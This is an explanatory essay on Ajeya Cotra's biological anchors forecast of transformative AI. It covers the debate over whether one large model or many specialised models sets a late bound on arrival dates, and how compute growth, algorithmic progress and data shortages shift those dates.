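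The formula also leaves out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Adapting a model to one job may take little compute, but a transformative model would have to do many jobs. If each adaptation took 0.1% of the original training compute, a thousand of them would double the total. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each stage of training separately, with its own horizon.

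If five competing companies each train their own transformative model, they pay for five training runs in total. This extra cost does not change Cotra's forecast date, because she asked only when the first project could afford one run.

The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run a simulated world in which a model might learn. This is negligible for text, images and video. For video games, Cotra believed that the game itself used about as much computation as the program playing it, and she expected that larger models would use more than the game. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that leaving this computation out is much less safe for the evolution anchor, since the natural environment may be at least as complex as the brains of the animals in it.

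A developer also has to pay to run the model once it is trained. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. They spend more on training than a given level of performance requires, but save money each time the model is used.

Finally, a run that is affordable may still take too long. Filan gave Cotra the example of a 10³⁰ FLOP run on a computer that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would take about 300 years. She replied that training can often process many data points at once. A developer with 100 million data points might process 100,000 in parallel and need only 1,000 steps in sequence. But if each data point lasts a subjective year, those steps take 1,000 subjective years, so the model has to run at 1,000 times human speed to finish within one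 calendar year. Cotra thought training would probably be fast enough for the short and medium horizons, but was unsure about the longest horizons and the evolution anchor.

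## What did the report say about routes that use several models, and does its argument hold?

Cotra treated training one large model as one of many possible routes to transformative AI. She calls this route, which her estimates cover, the "big model path", and discusses alternatives in a section of Part 4 called "What if TAI is developed through a different path?" One is a distributed economic transition, in which a broad range of technologies together bring about the change. The best-known picture of this kind at the time was Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal of many separate AI services, each with a limited job. Another alternative is a single transformative program that owes little to modern machine learning.

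In 2021 Cotra told Filan that developers might write part of the software by hand, train several specialised models, and transform the economy with the combination before anyone could train a single model that would do so by itself. Transformative AI would then come earlier than her calculation suggests. It could also come later, because a project might be able to afford the computation and know how to train the model but lack the data or the training environments (settings in which a model can practise a task and get feedback). Cotra thought these considerations outside her calculation added a lot of uncertainty, though less than the 22 orders of magnitude already in her estimate of the training requirement.

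### How far could narrower models go?

Cotra looks most closely at narrower models in Part 3, where she estimates that quick feedback is enough to automate or speed up more than 5% of valuable work. She guesses that this is true whether one measures labour by hours, wages or value added.

Her main example is the customer service program, which a developer makes by training a general language model further on recorded calls. The company feeds the model a live transcript of each new call and turns its replies into speech, and a person can take over when necessary. Customers or supervisors rate the calls, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings and uses its predictions to improve the first.

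The horizon is at most the length of a call, usually a few minutes. Cotra expected it to be much shorter because a large part of the training goes into learning ordinary English, for which feedback comes with almost every word. A representative can also often choose the right reply without thinking ahead to the end of the call.

She also describes two products that suggested code to programmers as they typed. TabNine, from 2019, used a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about two million files of code, and Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, from 2020, used one with about 0.37 billion. Cotra thought such models were already slightly useful, and that developers could improve them with quick signals such as whether the code runs and passes its tests. Her transformative model would have at least 200,000 times as many parameters as either, so useful specialised models can need far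 less computing power.

Automating 5% of labour is still a long way from transforming the economy. If software did 5% of all work at no cost, and the displaced workers were equally productive in other jobs, output would rise once, by about 5%, which is less than two years of ordinary growth. A distributed transition would need specialised programs to spread through nearly all the slow parts of the economy.

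In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that some combination of AI systems would probably automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without a single "master run" in which one model learned the hardest and broadest tasks by trial and error. He expected narrow systems to prove useful at a limited set of tasks first, as translation and search already had. Their success would bring in money and attention, produce more data on how people work with AI, and make it clearer what was stopping the systems from doing more. Better designs and larger training runs would then let them take on broader parts of each job.

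Karnofsky wrote that the report "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI in a particular way, and that they almost certainly won't build it that way. He still relied on the report more than on almost anything else in his thinking about when transformative AI might arrive.

### Why might the route not matter?

Cotra's reasoning in Part 4 is that by the time the big model path is affordable, somebody will plausibly have developed transformative AI by that path or by a cheaper one. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

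1. The big model path works. Some amount of computation is enough to train a transformative model with methods like those of 2020.
2. For each year, the calculation gives the right probability that some project can afford that amount.
3. A project that can afford the computation also has everything else it needs, and goes ahead.
4. If another route would get there sooner, somebody takes it.

If all four hold, transformative AI should arrive no later than the year in which the big model path becomes affordable, and it may arrive long before. The calculation then gives a late bound on the arrival date, which Karnofsky and others call a "soft upper bound". The 47% chance that the path is affordable by 2050 becomes a chance of at least 47% that transformative AI exists by then. This is what Cotra meant when she wrote that her probabilities "should be underestimates". If the probability for a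 given year is too low, the forecast date is too late.

The number of models makes no difference to this argument. If ten specialised models can transform the economy sooner than one big model, developers will use them and the transformation will come earlier. If the ten would take longer, developers can still use the big model. The forecast for one big model therefore gives the latest date by which the transformation should be possible, even if it happens by another route, provided that one big model can transform the economy at all.

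Yudkowsky (2021) is an unlikely supporter of the fourth premise. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy, argues that AI researchers, like other buyers, look for whatever is cheapest and arrives first. One of his examples is mixture of experts, a technique for training smaller networks in pieces and combining them. He did not expect it to lead anywhere, but if it did, developers could train "slices of brains" with fewer examples instead of whole brains with many.

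He also describes a winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. It averaged the predictions of 107 models, because researchers at the time had no standard way to get better results by putting the same effort into one larger model. Whether one model or many gives better results for the same effort therefore depends on what researchers know how to do, and by 2020 one model had become the better choice.

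The late bound does not collapse if the premises sometimes fail. Let A be the year in which the big model path becomes affordable, T the year in which transformative AI arrives, and q the probability that T comes after A. Then, for any year Y:

P(T ≤ Y) ≥ P(A ≤ Y) − q

If there is a 20% chance that the argument fails, the chance of transformative AI is at least 27% by 2050 instead of 47%, and at least 58% by 2100 instead of 78%. These are worst cases, since they assume the argument fails only when the path is affordable by the year in question. Cotra did not make this calculation, but it shows how much depends on the first and third premises.

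### Would the big model work?

Cotra based the first premise on what she called the theoretical feasibility of local search. A local search makes many small changes to a design and keeps the ones that help. Evolution produced the human brain this way, and training a neural network is also a local search, so she assumed that enough training would find a transformative model. The 10% probability she gave to "none of these" anchors covers the possibility that finding one would take more computation than evolution used, or that no amount would be enough.

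One commenter on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that machine learning doesn't need a million times as much computation as a comparison with the brain suggests. Cotra's distribution is wide enough to include that possibility. A million times the medium-horizon median is 3 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below the evolution anchor. But the commenter was right that the middle of the distribution depends on how efficient human methods are compared with evolution's, and that Cotra had to judge this from loose comparisons, such as the one between cameras and eyes.

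Yudkowsky raised two separate objections. He suspected that GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with existing techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He also thought the first successful system might contain a large component that isn't a neural network. In that case, the quantities Cotra estimates, which are a model's computation per second, its number of parameters and the number of examples it needs, might not be properties of that system.

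Yudkowsky illustrated his objection to such comparisons with the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently.

The late bound fails if the big model would never work, but it can still hold if the first successful design is something else. For example, the cost of the big model would still limit how long the world has to wait for ten specialised programs, even though they have no single horizon or parameter count.

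Yudkowsky argues that the forecast date is predictably too late, because researchers will find a method that needs less compute. He also argues that the calculation gives no upper bound on the date, because the big model probably wouldn't work. His imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy replies that Yudkowsky has to choose between these arguments. If the big model would work, methods that need less compute make the forecast too late, but if it wouldn't, the calculation gives no reason to think the date is too late rather than too early. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He decides that we can learn very little about dates from the biological estimate, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate, happens to imply earlier dates.

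Karnofsky replied in December 2021 that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, and he quoted Part 4 at length to show it. He took Yudkowsky's doubt about the big model more seriously. He did not expect the exact GPT architecture to produce transformative AI, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given an enormous amount of computation and decades to develop new ideas and training environments. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true, whereas Yudkowsky had called the original tentative and probably false.

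He did not accept the comparison with electricity. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had systematically improved as its power use rose, if it had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if nothing better were available to measure. He thought computation met these conditions.

The two also disagreed about how soon a new approach would replace deep learning. Yudkowsky thought three decades was plenty of time for major shifts in such a heavily researched field. He thought that if developers were still using deep learning when the decisive system arrived, it would be because the system had arrived early. Karnofsky answered that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been a leading contender throughout the history of AI. He suggested that earlier research may have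 changed direction more often because it was making less progress, and thought it was a mistake to be confident that something new would dominate by 2040.

In a February 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten sides with Karnofsky, on the grounds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred and AI systems had kept improving fairly predictably with more computation and better algorithms. The closest thing to such a shift was the move in 2024 towards letting models compute for longer before they answer. This record makes an early ceiling for large neural networks much less likely than it seemed to Yudkowsky in 2021, although no training run has come close to the 10³¹ FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

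The same article credits Yudkowsky for the structure of his argument. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and that transformative AI would arrive before Cotra's median in both cases. So far, deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly. Cotra's argument about cheaper routes has the same structure, but she kept her median as her central estimate, while he concluded that it was too late.

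### Is computation what holds development back?

The third premise is weaker. In the report, Cotra acknowledged that, strictly speaking, she should lower her probabilities somewhat in case the datasets and environments were not ready when the computation was. A commenter who had worked on tests for language models considered this the weakest part of the report. The commenter argued that GPT-3 was a lucky case because people had already written an enormous amount of text, and predicting the next word turns all of it into training data. For harder skills, nobody knew what the right data would look like or how to check whether the existing data contained enough to learn from.

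The commenter gave the example of a physics textbook with the answers to its exercises at the back. A model can predict those answers properly only if it has learned to do the exercises. It was unclear whether any collection of text contained enough such material to teach a model physics, and the commenter doubted that GPT-3 was learning any. Language models have since become very good at such exercises, but developers also train them on many problems with checkable answers, so they did have to add something to the text.

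Another commenter thought money would solve the problem. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect data.

Cotra's own figures suggest that those people could not produce enough training data by hand. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would work 20 million hours in total, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ seconds. By her formula, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, each lasting one second in the simplest case. If the staff produced one example per second, they would supply about one nine-thousandth of what the model needs. They could help much more by building environments in which copies of the model generate their own experience, as AlphaStar did by playing StarCraft. The commenter's proposal may therefore work for skills that a developer can turn into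 something like a game with a score, but it is less convincing for skills that people can judge only slowly and one case at a time.

Karnofsky found the objection about data stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had concentrated on, and agreed that the report should have said more about it. He still accepted the report's overall numbers. If computation became plentiful and data scarce, he expected companies to turn to data, and they would have decades to work on it. They could record how researchers and contractors do their jobs, or design products that collect useful data. He thought science and engineering might be especially easy to learn from digital records. Simulated competition between AI systems would take a lot of computation, but it might also provide a rich enough environment, much as competition between people provides most of the challenge in human life.

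In a review under Cotra's 2020 announcement, a reader argued that the framework doesn't assume computation is the bottleneck. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the training requirement a lot and then lower it over time as data collection improves. The spreadsheet does allow this, but the reader admits that it makes the model harder to use and the results less interesting. Cotra could extrapolate the price of computation from past prices, but nobody has a similar record for the supply of suitable training environments, so the resulting date would depend mainly on a guess.

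A simpler adjustment is to change the weights. The commenter who proposed hiring 2,000 people estimated that about half of Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers a severe shortage of data, and invited sceptics to replace that 5% with, for example, 25%. That raises "none of these", the last row of her table, to 30%. If the other rows shrink in proportion, the chance that the big model path is open falls from 47% to about 37% by 2050, and from 78% to 61% by 2100. This calculation overstates the effect, because it assumes that every severe shortage lasts until the end of the century.

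A lack of training data for the hardest parts of research would probably delay both routes, but it would delay a single transformative model more than a group of specialised models. Developers could still train specialised models for call centres, which have recordings, and for programming, where tests show within seconds whether code works. A single transformative model also has to learn the skills for which feedback is scarce. With a group of specialised models, people could do some of the work that needs those skills, but this would succeed only if their work did not hold back everything else.

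### Does the bound cover the effect on the economy?

Even if the third premise holds, it supports a conclusion only about a trained model. Transformative AI also has to speed up growth, and The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the activities hardest to improve limit growth. In its example, a hundredfold increase in writing speed might only double the size of the economy.

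A simple economy shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all workers write and half construct buildings, and people want the two products in fixed proportion. If writing becomes a hundred times faster, almost all the writers can move to construction. The number of builders then nearly doubles, and so does output, but output cannot rise further until construction improves too. The Gradient describes the same pattern in recent decades. Technology made televisions and food much cheaper, while healthcare and education remained labour-intensive and took up a growing share of people's income.

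This problem is more serious for specialised models than for a transformative one. By definition, copies of a transformative model would speed up growth tenfold if people used them wherever they were useful, so the model must somehow be able to improve the slow sectors. Specialised models have to cover those sectors one by one, and the last to improve may matter most.

But the definition only considers what would happen if people used the copies. Laws might keep AI out of hospitals and schools, or patients and parents might insist on human staff. The late bound would then still apply to the year somebody could build the model, but not to the year growth speeds up. The bound also depends on the convention of dropping the model into the economy of 2020. If weaker systems have already automated much of the work, one after another over several decades, growth may never reach 32% a year, even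 though the economy ends up just as automated. Nothing would then count as transformative AI, so an affordable transformative model would set no limit on when transformative AI arrives.

### Why is a late bound not a median?

If all four premises hold, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is at least 47%, so it could be 50% or 95%. If T never comes after A, the median of T can't be later than the median of A, which is 2052, but we can't tell from the argument how much earlier it might be.

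Cotra nevertheless decided that it was most reasonable to read her output as "a rough central estimate", neither conservative nor aggressive. She thought the argument about cheaper routes implied that her probabilities were too low, but that several other distortions made them too high, and she was unsure which effect was larger. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers disagreed and were fairly confident that the probabilities were at the low end. They gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute and had more confidence in the argument about other routes.

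The balance changes over time, which is why she expected the probability to be too high for 2025 and too low for 2075. Even if a company could pay for the computation by 2025, it would have had very little time to assemble datasets, test the model's reliability and satisfy regulators. The third premise is likely to fail in the early years, when there is effectively no late bound, and the fourth matters more as time passes.

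The errors in the two directions must cancel at some point between those dates, and Cotra placed that point near her median. She did not calculate it. She wrote that she was "mentally running together" many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

Cotra's anchors may already allow for some of the other routes. She treated each anchor as standing for a broad range of unknown ways to solve the problem at about that level of difficulty, not only the training run she described. Anyone who moves her dates earlier to account for other routes therefore risks counting some of them twice. That risk does not apply to routes that need far less computation than her anchors, and ten small specialised models could be one such route.

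The table shows how much the result depends on judgement. It starts from Cotra's 47% for 2050 and varies two quantities she did not estimate separately. The first is the share of cases in which the big model is affordable by 2050 but data or another obstacle delays it past then. The second is the chance that a different route, such as a group of specialised models, has succeeded by 2050. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently.

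| Affordable cases held up past 2050 | No other route by 2050 | 25% chance of another route | 50% chance of another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% | 53% | 69% |
| 40% | 28% | 46% | 64% |

Only the 47% comes from Cotra's calculation. The other figures range from 28% to 74%, so the median can be well before or well after 2050. Moving from one column to the next changes the figure about as much as moving between the top and bottom rows. In reality the routes are not independent, because a boom in AI investment, for example, would help all of them, and a shortage of data would hurt most of them.

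Some commenters thought an upper limit, even one as high as the evolution anchor, was more informative than this suggests. One imagined that all countries banned training runs more than ten times larger than the biggest so far, and that someone then proved that a run a hundred times larger than the biggest would produce human-level AI. The ban would rule out that run, but people should still expect human-level AI sooner than they did before the proof, because if a hundredfold increase is enough today, a tenfold increase may be enough after a decade of research.

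Another commenter suggested a rule for turning limits into probabilities. If all you know about a number is that it lies between two limits many orders of magnitude apart, a reasonable first guess is that it is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between them. If there are 20 orders of magnitude between the largest existing run and the upper limit, each has a 5% probability, and if there are 40, each has 2.5%. For the range from 10²³ FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run, to the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution anchor, this rule gives a median of 10³² FLOP.

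A sceptic in the same discussion objected that the two cases are not alike. Programmers often cut the computation an algorithm needs by a factor of ten. When they cut it by a factor of 10²⁰, the sceptic argued, they have almost always switched to a different kind of algorithm, and you can infer hardly anything about its needs from those of the old one. The sceptic seems right about the evolution anchor, where the gap is enormous. The objection is weaker for the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, since their methods are much closer to the ones developers actually use. In either case, the median depends on spreading the probability evenly, an extra assumption that does not follow from the upper limit.

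*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from 2022, calls the report the most useful one on the subject, but doubts that its arguments should make anyone much less uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later and harsher forum post, says that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 centred on Cotra's median, and that beliefs like this, reached by invalid reasoning, controlled how money was spent. A defender answered that the report was full of caveats and that Karnofsky had explained how to read it. The report does contain those caveats, but Cotra also recommended reading its output as a central estimate, so it was reasonable for critics to treat it as one.

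Karnofsky used Cotra's calculation to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend. He did not think it could pinpoint a year, because it leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He contrasted it with climate models, which are built to include every major influence on temperature and add them up to a best guess.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could understand |
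|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

He chose 2060 because he thought some project would by then be able to afford about the largest training run one could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100, a project could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed. He would have been "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most subjects he would have translated that into a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% here because he thought so unusual a claim carried a burden of proof.

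This adjustment makes his median 2060, later than Cotra's 2052. That would be impossible if her calculation gave a strict late bound, so he was evidently allowing for a fair chance that the argument fails. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he mentioned people who had studied the same analysis and arrived at medians no more than 15 years away. The report was therefore compatible with medians from the mid-2030s to 2060, depending on how readers weighed the factors it leaves out.

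The late bound supports the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges for 2060 and 2100, but not the upper ends, such as his view that a probability above 50% for 2036 is hard to defend, because a date by which something should have happened is no evidence that it won't happen sooner. For the upper ends, he relied on the burden of proof and the lack of strong arguments for an early date. He told Yudkowsky that someone who expects transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors will find nothing in the report that should change their mind. That includes anyone who expects a collection of specialised models to reach transformative AI first.

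## How many years do the report's dates gain or lose from this step?

If ten specialised models do the work of one transformative model, Cotra's date moves one to seven years earlier, depending on who pays for the training and how fast compute is growing at the time. Several of her other inputs can each move the date by a decade or more. But the number of models matters much more if the specialised models can also be less capable than the single model would have to be.

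### From powers of ten to years

The conversion uses effective compute, which is the FLOP in the largest affordable training run multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since 2020. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If the required compute falls by d powers of ten, the run becomes affordable earlier by this many years:

Years = d / log₁₀ g

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, and Epoch AI's estimate from later data was 10.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years at the first rate and slightly less than one year at the second.

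The 3.6 figure fits Cotra's assumptions only for the 2020s. The next table multiplies her three trends together, assuming that a training run cost $4 million in 2020 and that the compute needed for a given result halves every two and a half years.

| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years per power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 3.0 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
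| 2025 to about 2042 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| After spending reaches its cap | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| After algorithms also stop improving | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.5 |

The first two rows average about 3.6 from 2020 to 2030. Spending reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2042 and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year. Growth slows more gradually in her actual curves than in the table as they approach their limits. But her median of 2052 falls well inside the slow period, when a tenfold increase takes about four years. A change in required compute therefore moves her median about twice as far as it would if the 3.6 average still held.

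### Ten specialists and a hundred

With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, training ten equal specialists that share no learning takes 6.3 times less compute in total than training the single model (0.8 orders of magnitude), and each specialist's run takes 63 times less (1.8 orders of magnitude). With a hundred specialists, the total falls by 1.6 orders of magnitude and each run by 3.6.

| Change | Powers of ten | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 1.8-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
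|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, total compute | 0.8 | 1.4 earlier | 3.2 earlier | 0.8 earlier |
| Ten specialists, largest run | 1.8 | 3.2 earlier | 7.1 earlier | 1.7 earlier |
| A hundred specialists, total compute | 1.6 | 2.9 earlier | 6.3 earlier | 1.6 earlier |
| A hundred specialists, largest run | 3.6 | 6.5 earlier | 14 earlier | 3.5 earlier |
| Ten full-size specialists, total compute | 1.0 | 1.8 later | 3.9 later | 1.0 later |

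For Cotra's median of 2052, 14 years is slightly too high. Moving the date back that far reaches the years before 2042, when compute grows faster, so the gain is closer to 13 years.

The right measure is total compute if one project pays for all the specialists, or the largest run if each company pays for its own. Separately funded specialists are easy to imagine in the 2020s but harder to imagine after 2042, when Cotra's single project already spends as much as the cap allows. Ten companies that each spent that much would together spend 10% of American GDP. They could come from several countries or train their models in different years, but the seven-year gain in the table is probably still too high, and the gain of about three years is more realistic.

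Shared learning reduces the gain further. If half of the full model consists of knowledge that all ten specialists need, each specialist is 55% of the full size. The largest run is then about a third as large as the single model's, which saves only ten months at 3.6-fold growth. All ten runs together would become affordable a year later than the single model's. Unequal horizons also reduce the gain. In the earlier example, where one specialist has to do all the slow learning, its run is about a sixth as large as the single model's, and the gain falls from 3.2 years to 1.4.

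The delay in the last row of the table would rarely occur, because a company would train the single model instead. It would pay for ten full-size runs only if no single model could learn all ten jobs, and then the route whose cost Cotra estimated would not work.

One can also estimate the change in probability for a fixed year, which avoids the question of growth rates. If the 90% probability Cotra gave to her anchors were spread evenly over the 22 powers of ten her estimate spans, each power of ten would hold about 4%. Ten specialists would then raise the chance that the training is affordable by 2050 from 47% to between 50% and 54%, and a hundred would raise it to between 54% and 62%. Her distribution is denser in the middle, so the real effect would be somewhat larger.

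### The brain and the horizon

Crossing all 22 powers of ten would take about 40 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and much longer at the slower rates Cotra assumed for later decades. According to Epoch AI, her curve reaches 10% in 2031 and 90% after 2100. Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's output, and that she was uncertain "between 10 years and 80 years".

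She also told Filan that the inputs that matter most are, first, the brain's FLOP per second, since every anchor depends on it directly or indirectly, and second, the effective horizon length.

For the neural network anchors, a tenfold overestimate of the brain's computation has the same effect as splitting the work among ten specialists and counting only the largest run. If the brain uses a tenth of the estimated FLOP, the model needs a tenth of the computation per second and a tenth of the parameters, which makes the training run 63 times smaller. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that is again a difference of 3.2 years. Cotra put the uncertainty in the brain estimate at a couple of powers of ten, so the choice between one model and ten matters about as much as an ordinary error in that estimate.

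The horizon matters much more. With the growth rates in the first table, and before any limits on algorithms apply, the median short-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2035, the medium-horizon run in about 2044 and the long-horizon run in about 2058. Someone confident that feedback within minutes is enough should therefore expect an affordable run 23 years earlier than someone confident that years are needed.

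Astral Codex Ten argues that the horizon hardly affects the result, for two reasons. The short and long horizons lie on either side of the medium one, so using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. And the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model is about twelve powers of ten, so the differences between horizons look small beside the effect of faster growth.

The first reason explains why Cotra's median is stable when she averages over horizons, but it does not help a reader who believes in one horizon and wants to know the date. The second reason is hard to accept at Cotra's own growth rates, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven powers of ten apart, more than half of the whole gap. It is more convincing if compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because compute then increases by seven powers of ten in slightly less than seven years.

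The same article suggests that a horizon of years is probably too long. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into shorter parts. Many employees at AI companies may not stay for a year, yet long projects can still be finished by one employee taking over from another. This suggests that useful work seldom needs a single worker with a very long horizon. But a project's length need not equal Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training.

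### How fast does effective compute grow?

The growth rate of training compute has a larger effect than the number of models. The medium-horizon median is 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3's 2020 training run. If compute grew steadily by 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that median by 2041. If it grew by 10.7-fold a year, it would get there by 2031. The faster rate brings the date forward by about ten years, while using ten specialists brings it forward by two or three.

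Most of the difference comes from algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when they actually became three times as efficient. She had told readers that she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

Besides the study of image classifiers, Cotra had figures for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. The time it needed on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for two decades. A colleague's reading of an older survey of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy tasks, such as the image benchmark, where researchers have already found most of the simple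 improvements.

One of Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress than her evidence showed depends on the choice of a single model. She thought halving the compute needed for a transformative model might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. A specialist model that works only with language would not need progress in motor control.

Suppose the compute needed to train specialists halves every 16 months, the rate researchers measured for image classifiers, while the compute needed to train the single model falls at Cotra's slower rate. A medium-horizon training run would then become affordable five to six years earlier for specialists, even if their smaller size saved no compute. If algorithms can improve only a thousandfold in total, the gain shrinks to less than a year, because both kinds of model come close to that limit by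 the mid-2040s.

There is also evidence that smaller models benefit less from new algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to innovations whose benefit grows with scale, and concludes that progress for small models has been several powers of ten smaller than people had thought. The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison, so progress can look exponential or nonexistent. If smaller models do benefit less, the savings from specialisation would be smaller, although perhaps only slightly in Cotra's central case, where even a model a tenth of the full size would have 30 trillion parameters.

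Other recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher and very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, a figure Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI, then a tenfold increase in effective compute takes between four and fourteen months across that interval. The saving from ten specialists, counting only the largest run, would then be between about seven months and two years. But matching what another developer has already achieved is easier than being first, so these rates are probably too fast for the first transformative model.

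Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for treating the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms as fixed values instead of ranges. Astral Codex Ten quotes this criticism and suggests that formally testing ranges for both could have shown how much the forecast depended on them. Cotra's model included great uncertainty about how much compute a transformative model needs, but almost none about how fast the supply of compute would grow.

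### Crox's corrected forecast

In 2025 John Crox checked these growth rates in a later model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model originally gave a date in the early 2040s, but gives about 2030 with Epoch AI's figures.

Crox changed two of Davidson's original settings. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, which alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute that full automation would require from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, a figure he inferred from his estimate that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes gave a date in late 2028, and he settled on about 2030 after considering slower and faster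 scenarios.

Correcting the growth rates therefore accounts for only part of the shift to 2030. The rest comes from a much lower estimate of how large a system must be to be capable enough. That estimate depends on a judgement about what share of research AI systems could already do, which Crox himself said was hard to ground in data. He wrote that the forecast would change substantially if the true share was 0.25% or 15%.

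### What happens with other forecasters' inputs?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, asking 169 people for forecasts about existential risks and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 were experts. Hadshar, working with the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet.

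| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time for the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time for that cost afterwards | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time for the compute a result requires | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, the chance that the training run is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%, and the chance that it is affordable by 2100 falls from 78% to 60%. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but much lower spending. Their largest run in 2025 uses about a sixteenth as many FLOP as hers, and their effective compute then doubles each year, while hers grows 2.5-fold.

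The 26-percentage-point fall is larger than the rise even a hundred specialists would produce in the rough calculation above. The fall comes entirely from prices, spending and algorithms, because Hadshar left the anchors and the single model unchanged.

The superforecasters had answered a question about image classifiers, while Cotra had slowed her rate to allow for a harder task. Hadshar made a similar adjustment to their answers as a check, and the results hardly changed. A more serious problem is that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of actual prices and spending already contradicted some of the forecasts, even though the forecasters had answered two years after Cotra and about a nearer date. The 20% figure is therefore useful for testing the model's sensitivity, but it is not a good forecast.

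With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 60% chance of an affordable transformative model by 2100. Yet the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100 was only 2.75%, and the experts' was 19%. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth about twice that fast. The superforecasters must therefore disagree with her mostly about something other than the three trends, such as whether enough compute would produce a transformative model, or whether such a model would change the economy so much.

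### The number of models and what they must be able to do

The calculation for specialists divides a fixed amount of ability among several models. It assumes that ten specialists have as many parameters in total as the transformative model, and that feedback takes as long to arrive. Changing how capable the systems have to be affects the dates more than dividing the ability among models does.

In one of Cotra's examples, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Her central case for a transformative model with a one-second horizon is 5.5 powers of ten higher, or about ten years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Another of her examples is programs that complete code as a programmer types, which were already slightly useful in 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters. By her formula, a model of that size needs 9.5 powers of ten less training compute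 than a transformative one with the same horizon, or 17 years at the same growth rate.

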